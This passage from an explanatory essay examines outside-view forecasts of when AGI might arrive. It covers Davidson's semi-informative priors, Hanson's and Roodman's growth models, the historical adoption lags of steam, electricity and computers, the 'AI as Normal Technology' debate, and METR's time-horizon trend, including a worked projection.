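If *v* is the number of virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *N* failures is 1/(1/*f* + *N*/*v*). Laplace's rule is the special case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *n* trials is

*n* / (1/*f* − 1 + *N* + *n*).

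Setting *f* = 1/2, *N* = 64 and *n* = 16 gives 16/81, the same 20% as before. Davidson prefers *f* = 1/300 when a trial is a calendar year, which gives 16/379, or about 4%. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years, so choosing *f* amounts to estimating at the outset how long the project will take.

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, then *N* = 70. With *n* = 10, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%, using Laplace's *f*, and 10/379, or about 2.6%, using *f* = 1/300. Both figures are new calculations with the same formula and do not appear in the 2021 report.

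Nearly all of the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from the shorter window rather than from six more years of failure. With only the 64 failures known in 2020, the chance for a ten-year window would be 2.7%. The six extra failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the forecast for a full 16 years after 2026 is still 4.2%. The only fact the model uses about AI research in those six years is that it did not produce AGI, so the result would be the same whether AI systems had stagnated or had come very close to human ability.

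Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking what size of update seems reasonable. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 years of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, the chance falls to 1/600, which would make sense only if AGI had to be either very easy or extremely hard. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, as if the forecaster had known from the start almost exactly how hard the problem was. One virtual success gives 1/150 and half of one gives 1/200, and he considers values in that range sensible. The choice within that range has a modest effect on the forecast. At *f* = 1/300, halving the number from one to a half lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

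The start date matters little at this value of *f* too, unless it is very early. Starting in 2000, roughly when a computer comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%. But that counts a Bronze Age year as much as a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by the amount of technological progress in them, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the forecast rose to about 3%.

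### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The result depends far more on *f*. With a 1956 start and calendar-year trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if *f* is 1/50, 8.9% if it is 1/100, 1.5% if it is 1/1000 and 0.5% if it is 1/3000. Davidson used four reference classes to choose among these values.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | How informative he found it |
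|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
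| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his conservative estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300.

A common objection to AGI is that it would change the world enormously, and such changes are rare, so its arrival in any one year should be unlikely. Davidson quantified this objection using the class of transformative technologies. He assumed that history contains two such changes and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. The chance of AGI in particular must be lower than the chance of any transformative technology.

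Current projects provide a check on the method. If scientific fields are working on ten transformative technologies and we give each a generous first-trial probability, we will predict that several of them arrive per decade. He therefore set a ceiling on *f* by assuming that, on average, fewer than half a technology of this kind would arrive in ten years.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long well-known conjectures took to resolve and found that each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved per year. But proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, so Davidson gave this class the least weight. Venn described this dilemma in 1866: the classes most like the case at hand have the poorest statistics.

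He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, without using a formula to combine the classes. He calls all the arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He says he picked these classes because he could get numbers out of them, not because they were the most relevant. His reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time between first conceiving of a technology and achieving it, such as the time from the ancient Greeks' idea of flight to the Wright brothers. He did not work out what these would imply, but they would presumably support lower values.

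### Counting researchers or computing power instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960 and they use vastly more computing power. Davidson therefore ran the model with two other definitions of a trial, and both raise the forecast.

In the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He counts percentage increases because research usually brings diminishing returns, and because he is uncertain about even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take. He chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as in the calendar-year version. For the typical rate he used 4.3% a year, the average growth of research effort in the United States from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, based mainly on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over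 the previous 20 years.

We can roughly reproduce his result by hand. At 11% growth, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 count as about 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. The forecast rises less than growth does because faster growth adds to the failures already observed as well as to the attempts still to come.

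Under the other definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. This requires an estimate of how much computing power matters compared with research. Davidson based his on a finding by the AI company OpenAI that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and he estimates that total research effort doubled about once in the same period. So he assumed that one doubling of research effort is worth about five doublings of computing power.

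He also had to forecast how fast computing power would grow. The largest system in 2020 was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and cost around $4.6 million. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036. By then, developers would spend $100 million on the largest training run under a conservative assumption, or $100 billion under an aggressive one. These assumptions give a 7% and a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, respectively.

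His central figure for this definition is 15%, higher than either, because he averaged these results with others based on rough estimates from biology. In one, he assumes an even chance of AGI once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which he puts at 10²⁴ operations. Another uses the computation performed by all animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Davidson concedes that this "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". A comparison with the brain is a claim about what AGI would require, so the 15% is not purely an outside-view estimate.

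These versions depend on forecasts that may prove wrong, but even large errors have limited effects. If research effort grew by 21% a year instead of 11%, the researcher-year estimate would rise from 8% to 11%, and with 3% growth it would fall to about 3%. Raising the cost of the largest training run a thousandfold, from $100 million to $100 billion, less than doubles the forecast. Someone who thinks Davidson badly underestimated the growth of AI research since 2021 should therefore raise the estimate, but the model would still not give a high probability of AGI by 2036.

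### The combined forecast

To reach an overall figure, Davidson gave each version of the model an initial weight, then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. For example, a version that had given a 50% chance of no AGI by then doubles in weight relative to one that had given 25%. He also reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
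|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

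The high estimate also puts most of its weight on late start dates, which remove most of the evidence from past failures. He set the weights by intuition and considers the low and high estimates quite extreme, because each combines several independent assumptions that push the result the same way.

Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives further probabilities from the central curve: about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050, and 50% only after 2100. It uses Davidson's inputs, so it isn't an independent estimate.

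Davidson also calculated in advance that the central forecast should fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. That date has passed, so 4.6% is now the more relevant figure, though it still relies on forecasts made in 2021 about research and computing power.

These numbers are lower than the estimates in the expert surveys available when he wrote, and they will seem very cautious to someone who thinks AGI almost certain by 2036. But a one-in-five chance by 2100 is bullish to someone who dismisses AGI this century as science fiction, and the method behind it uses no evidence of progress in AI.

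### How much decades of failure show

Davidson found that AI researchers' long record of failing to build AGI is much weaker evidence against its arriving soon than people often claim. How much we should learn from a failure depends on how surprising it is, and 64 years without AGI is surprising only to someone who expected quick success.

He illustrates this with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller had expected rain on half of all days, their estimate of the daily chance of rain should fall from 1/2 to 1/12. If they had expected rain on only one day in 50, it should fall only slightly, from 1/50 to 1/60. AGI is like the second case. With *f* = 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

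A very low forecast has to rest on something other than the years of failure. In the calendar-year version, a person who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have started from a 1956 median estimate of about 1,500 years, and the failures since then barely change that person's forecast. They may have good grounds for such a low starting point, but then they should defend those grounds instead of citing the 64 years without success.

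The failures do count against very bullish starting points. If we count calendar years from 1956 and use one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 failed years can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high *f* is. The failures count more heavily if we allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that it is. If *f* is 1/10, the failures raise that chance to 67% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 is 5.9%. If *f* is 1/100, they raise it only to 29%, and the forecast is 6.3%, slightly higher than the forecast from the more optimistic starting point.

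The record of failure to build AGI is good evidence against confidence that it is imminent, if that confidence rests only on how easy the problem seemed at the outset, but it does little to show that AGI is centuries away.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious complaint is that the answer depends on a number nobody can measure. One reader went further and called the approach useless, in a comment on a copy of the explainer posted to LessWrong as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. The reader doubted that a "first trial" is clearly defined, let alone that it has a sensible probability.

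Davidson answers part of this. He chooses *f* and the length of a trial together, so that counting in months instead of years makes no material difference. He also shows that the model can be restated without trials, as a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take. In that form, *f* = 1/300 expresses a belief that 100 years of effort would have about a 25% chance of success. We can argue about that belief without deciding what counts as the first attempt.

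But that belief has to come from outside the model. Varying *f* across Davidson's preferred range, from 1/1000 to 1/100, changes the calendar-year forecast by a factor of six. Anyone choosing *f* today also knows that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century. If that hindsight makes a low value seem natural, the same failures lower the forecast twice, once through the choice of *f* and again when the model updates on them.

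Other critics object to the assumption that each trial has the same chance of success. They argue that AGI surely required many advances, one building on another, so it could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and tested models in which researchers must complete several independent tasks. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, so only the spread of that chance over time differed from the original model. The new models gave lower chances in the early decades and higher chances later, and the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. When the steps had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chances after 50 years were within a factor of about two of the original model's.

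The results stay close because none of these models includes how many tasks remain, so for all the forecaster in isolation knows, researchers may have only one left. Adding that information can lower the forecast sharply. In one of his examples, each task had a generous first-trial probability of 1/2 in 1956. If one task remains unsolved in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three remain, and success on one would tell us nothing about the others, the chance is 0.8% by 2036 and 22% by 2120. The three-task case is extreme, because researchers who had solved 997 tasks out of 1,000 would normally expect to solve the last three too.

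The model's most serious limitation is that it leaves out partial progress. Davidson deliberately left it out because he wanted a starting point that people could reach before arguing about how close current systems are to AGI, and he expected them to adjust it afterwards. He thought the systems of 2020 were so far from AGI that the model's forecasts for the next few years were too high. Other evidence he mentioned, such as expert surveys, would raise the longer-range forecasts.

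Davidson also explained when a model like this stops being useful. If Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, there is no reason to estimate it from the number of years without one. Similarly, the number of transistors on a chip has risen steadily, so we can forecast it by extrapolating the trend rather than counting the years in which it failed to reach some target. The more reliable our measurements of progress towards AGI become, the less weight we should give to a count of failed years. People who distrust those measurements have more reason to stay close to Davidson's figures.

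Another objection is that the same method would assign a substantial chance to almost anything people have long hoped for, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different, because no serious scientific field is working on either, the search began long ago, and we have much better reason to suspect that they are impossible. Human brains, by contrast, show that general intelligence can exist. This reply is convincing for these examples, but it relies on the forecaster's judgement of which fields are serious and which goals are feasible. It is also harder to apply to small changes in the goal. Davidson acknowledges that his method of choosing *f* might give the same value if AGI were defined slightly more or less strictly.

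We also don't know how well the method predicts. Davidson suggested testing it on a list of technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, to see whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time, but he left that for future research. The absence of AGI since his report can't replace such a test. Laplace's rule, which he rejected, gave a 92% chance that AGI would not arrive between 2021 and the end of 2026, and his preferred value, *f* = 1/300, gave 98%, so six years without AGI would barely distinguish the two.

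## What past growth and past technologies suggest

Two well-known outside views on AI come from economic history, and they lead to opposite forecasts. Researchers who study output over thousands of years find that growth has sped up several times, and some of them think AI could speed it up again. Others study steam, electricity and computers, each of which took decades to change the economy, and expect AI to be just as slow. Both forecasts are about the economy, so neither directly predicts how soon AI systems will gain new abilities.

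### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson worked out the figures behind the list of accelerations that he later used to argue against Yudkowsky. He took estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, and fitted a series of "modes" to them. In each mode, output doubles at a fixed interval. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, although brain size isn't a measure of output.

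| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson estimated the doubling time of the next growth mode by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble one of the last three, which were by factors of about 150, 140 and 250. He divided the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor and got 2.1, 2.3 and 1.3 weeks.

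The date of this change is much less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparing the industrial mode with the brain mode instead gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

The result also depends on how the modes combine. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, Hanson's preferred model sets total output at (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*). The switch between modes is abrupt when *a* is large and very gradual when *a* is near zero. He also tried adding the modes, which fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. That version needs an extra mode around 1730, so two of its speed-ups are small, and its next doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper,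 Hanson wrote that the data only "weakly" suggest a faster mode within the next century.

He was bolder in 2008. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for IEEE Spectrum, predicts that a similar speed-up would soon have the economy doubling in "a week to a month". But the article's own figures, a current doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, give three weeks to three months.

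We can partly test the method by using it to predict industry from the earlier modes. The first two speed-ups imply an industrial doubling time between 3.7 and 6 years, close to the 6.3 years in Hanson's fitted model. But the world economy has never doubled that fast, which would take growth of nearly 12% a year. The 6.3 years applies once the industrial mode has fully taken over, and in the model that transition reaches its halfway point in 2020. With his parameters, growth should have averaged a little over 5% a year between 2000 and 2019. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that output doubled over those years, which is 3.7% a year. The comparison is rough, since Roodman used a different data series, but growth did not accelerate as the model predicted.

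### One curve instead of several steps

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single equation to world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks, the equation is roughly *g* = *s* × *yᴮ*, where *y* is output, *g* is its growth rate and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes, but if *B* is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman put *B* at about 0.55.

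With that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next would take 13, the one after that 9, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the 41 years after the 19-year one, so the equation predicts infinite output around 2060.

Roodman's full model adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. In one simulated history growth explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

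He does not believe output will be infinite. He thinks a model that predicts this leaves out something important, and he reads the prediction as a sign that the world economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He also gives a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and got an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

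Roodman also tested the model against history by fitting it to the data up to each date and measuring how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his simulations, so the industrial revolution was faster than a smooth curve would predict. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low.

Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, presents this curve as an outside view in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. He contrasts it with what he calls a reasonable inside view, that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poor countries catch up. Here the outside view is bullish and the details of the case support caution, which reverses the usual association.

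### A century of steady growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output could ever grow by more than 30% a year. He found two conflicting trends. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so a simple extrapolation gives 30% within decades. But in the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

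How much the steady period counts against another acceleration depends partly on whether we measure it in years or in doublings of output. The years since 1820 are less than 2% of the time in Roodman's series but contain 43% of its doublings, so a century without acceleration is easier to dismiss as a pause if we count years. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found it unclear whether the long-run acceleration or the recent steady growth should get more weight.

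Davidson tried to settle this by explaining both trends. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. The economist Michael Kremer found some support for this in five regions long isolated from each other, whose ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. From about 1880, people in rich countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop. If AI systems could replace human workers, more output would buy more AI systems and the loop would start again. Without such systems, Davidson expects growth to slow as population growth does.

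He gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. In the survey he cites, every economist thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, but the survey did not mention AI or the long-run acceleration.

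Davidson's argument is no longer a pure outside view, since it depends on a theory of why growth changed, and that makes it easier to criticise. One objection, which he takes seriously, is that a few tasks AI can't do might hold back everything else. Another is that an approaching growth explosion should already be visible in economic data. Nordhaus (2015), in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, looked for early signs and concluded that an explosion was not near. Davidson accepted that such evidence makes an explosion unlikely within about 20 years.

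### How much the early data can support

Hanson's forecast rests on only three speed-ups, and the first compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of human output. Even with perfect measurements, a list containing only speed-ups can't show how likely another one is.

The population figures for ancient times are also rough estimates. An error of 50% in the estimate for AD 1 would be enough to change whether growth seems to have sped up between the start of farming and 1500. Garfinkel fitted a curve like Roodman's to population before 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, so these data can't show that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. He suspects that growth in each era may have stayed within some rough upper limit but otherwise been too messy to fit any simple curve.

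Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that no more will come. He also pointed out that episodes don't rule out an explosion, since Hanson's model has them and still predicts that the economy will double within weeks. We can reasonably conclude from this history that growth need not stay at 2%, but we can't confidently infer when it would accelerate or how fast.

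### Steam, electricity and computers

The second historical comparison is with general-purpose technologies, such as steam. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s. Older factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners gained little by replacing it with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own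 motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work.

Companies could first buy computers in the early 1950s, and Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth rose in about 1995, from roughly 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, and fell back about a decade later.

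The lag was about 100 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 to 45 for computers, depending on where we start. For AI, counting 25 years from the 2012 breakthroughs in neural networks gives 2037, while counting 40 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2062. This sample is as small as Hanson's, and the choice of lag and starting date changes the forecast by 25 years.

Part of each lag also came from slow improvement in the technology rather than slow adoption. Steam had its largest effect only after engineers had developed efficient high-pressure engines, and the computers of 1955 could do very little compared with those of 1995. Many businesses waited because the technology wasn't good enough yet. Anyone who applies the whole lag to AI assumes that AI will improve as slowly as steam engines did.

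Growth after these technologies spread also supports cautious forecasts. Output per person in the United States grew by about 2% a year over the 150 years in which the country adopted electricity, cars and computers. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, but none of them produced the kind of lasting acceleration that Hanson and Davidson describe.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow the same pattern, transforming the economy and society, but over decades. Prospect reports that Narayanan compares AI's importance to that of electricity or the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor here.

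*AI as Normal Technology* bases its case on separating three processes that run at different speeds. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan, in slides with the same title as the paper, adds a further stage in which people adapt to the technology, and stresses that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. A model may pass a law exam, but a firm still has to check its work, protect clients' secrets and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

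This is a claim about diffusion, and it could be true even if AI systems improved very quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they mean it to hold even if AI comes to improve itself. In the original essay they also make a claim about capability, calling "superintelligence" as usually conceived incoherent. The history of electric motors can't support that claim, so it needs separate arguments.

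One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual impacts wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because something without precedent could also spread gradually at first. It accepts much of the practical case for gradual impacts, including that benchmarks can mislead, that capable systems may be unreliable, and that organisations are slow to adopt tools where safety matters. So the two sides may agree about the next few years and still disagree about which reference class AI belongs to.

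The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, expects AI agents to take over AI research and speed up the development of the next systems. An AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them, so capability could advance quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still apply to the hospitals and banks.

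A system that could do an entire job might also need less reorganisation than an electric motor did, because a company could give it tasks as it would a new employee. Forecasts based on past growth and those based on past technologies differ mainly on whether AI will take over entire jobs. Davidson's growth explosion requires AI that replaces workers across most of the economy, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and spend more of their working time supervising AI.

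### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The share of US firms that say they use AI in the Census Bureau's regular survey rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, half of firms would use AI by about 2031. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to half of factory power, so AI seems to be spreading faster, but the measures differ. A firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same in the survey as one that has reorganised around AI. Narayanan makes a similar point about individuals. About 40% of American adults were said to use generative AI, but only for about an hour per working week, which would raise productivity by a fraction of a percentage point.

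Revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), and had reportedly passed $40 billion by August 2026 (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026). Anthropic's was reportedly above $65 billion that month, though this figure comes from a single unnamed source (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

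Bullish forecasters can fairly point out that a new growth mode would begin like this, as a small sector growing far faster than everything around it. These two companies' combined revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output, and if that share doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years to reach 10%. Hanson himself warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they become limited by the size of the whole economy. So we would expect rapid early revenue growth from either a new growth mode or an ordinary successful industry.

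Software is a better test of what happens after people adopt AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Slow adoption can't explain this gap, because these programmers were already using the tools.

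A calculation shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes about 77% of the original time, so the team can release 30% more. The rest of the work, such as testing and deciding what to build, has become the bottleneck. The extra code may also be less valuable. Either explanation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a capable model and a useful result, and fits Davidson's worry that a few tasks could hold back growth.

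### Whether slow adoption is evidence about capability

People often infer that AI can't do much because few firms use it for much. This inference is weaker the less surprising slow adoption would be if AI were very capable. Suppose a forecaster thinks slow adoption is 90% likely if AI can't yet replace most office workers and 60% likely if it can. If the forecaster started at even odds, seeing slow adoption should lower the probability that AI can replace these workers only from 50% to 40%. The history of electricity is a reason to think adoption could well be slow even if AI is very capable, because factories were slow to change even when the motors worked.

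Low use is stronger evidence of limited capability where adoption is easy. A freelance programmer can start using a new model within minutes, without anyone's permission. If such people tried a system and then stopped using it, that would be good evidence that it couldn't do their work. The software study is closer to this kind of evidence than the Census figures, and it counts against the claim that the tools in use could already take a typical project from idea to finished product without help. It is much weaker evidence about later systems. Adoption figures cover products that people have had time to try, so they can lag well behind the newest models. Direct measurements of capability are a better basis for forecasting it, and slow diffusion gives us little reason to expect those measurements to level off.

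Adoption could still affect capability through funding. AI companies pay for research and computing power with revenue and investment from people who expect more revenue. If customers found little use for the products, that funding would eventually shrink and progress would probably slow. OpenAI's revenue has at least doubled since 2025, so there is little sign of this yet.

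## Whether continuing a trend line counts as an outside view

Trend extrapolation in AI usually starts from test scores, so it forecasts capabilities rather than their economic effects. Many people who extend these trends say they are taking the outside view.

There is a good case that continuing a trend line counts as an outside view. Someone who continues a line uses past data and needs no theory of why AI systems improve. Each year of a steady series also resembles the next about as closely as it resembles the year before, which is roughly the condition Yudkowsky set for a reference class. And crude methods can be accurate. Simple algorithms roughly matched the human forecasters in a large tournament in 2022.

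On the other hand, the forecaster has to choose a data series, a starting date and a type of curve, and the data alone don't determine these choices. Someone who starts the line in 2024 because AI companies then began training systems to reason at length is relying on a claim about how AI works, which is inside-view reasoning. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure also requires the spread of outcomes across many similar cases, and a trend line provides only one.

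Extending a single trend line isn't an outside view in the strict sense. It would become one if the forecaster collected many past technology trends, checked how far off extending each one would have been, and used those errors to set the range for AI. The best-known extrapolations of AI progress don't do this.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the most cited series. It tracks each system's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. They range from tasks that take a person a few seconds or less, such as picking out the script from a list of four files, to tasks that take about 30 hours.

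METR timed the tasks by recruiting professionals with about five years' experience on average and recording more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length.

Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the system's horizon, the chance of success is

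*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and β is 0.86. The system then has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one.

Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and its o3 model had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Those two points imply 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days. The line through all the leading systems gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240.

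The doubling time seems more trustworthy than any one system's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a consistent error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses different tasks and estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, but its horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

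Even the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its test to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for systems since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Equal multiples may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

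### A worked projection

In METR's January 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, the projected horizon for that date is 60 × 2^(346/*d*) minutes.

| Doubling time | Systems behind the estimate | When it became public | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
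| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 2025 (as "about seven months" in March) | 190 minutes |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | January 2026 | 375 minutes |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2026 | 890 minutes |
| | | **Measured by METR** | **719 minutes (11 h 59 min)** |

The slowest rate gives a forecast almost four times too low, and the fastest gives one about a quarter too high. The horizon actually doubled about every 97 days.

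This comparison of the three rates isn't fair, because only the seven-month figure was available near the start of the period. METR published the other two a week before Opus 4.6 came out, and based them partly on systems from the projected period. One of those systems, Claude Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of 320 minutes.

Forecasters did have some warning in 2025. In a version of their paper that includes o3, Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was above the long-run line and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. The 2024 systems alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, though they had little confidence in a trend based on only seven systems. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days. Even a forecaster who used these rates would have projected only 320 or 355 minutes, less than half the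 measured horizon.

The measurement is also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the system solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. That range includes the projections from the two faster rates but not the one from the slowest. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Only the starting figure predates the correction, so it isn't strictly comparable with the final one.

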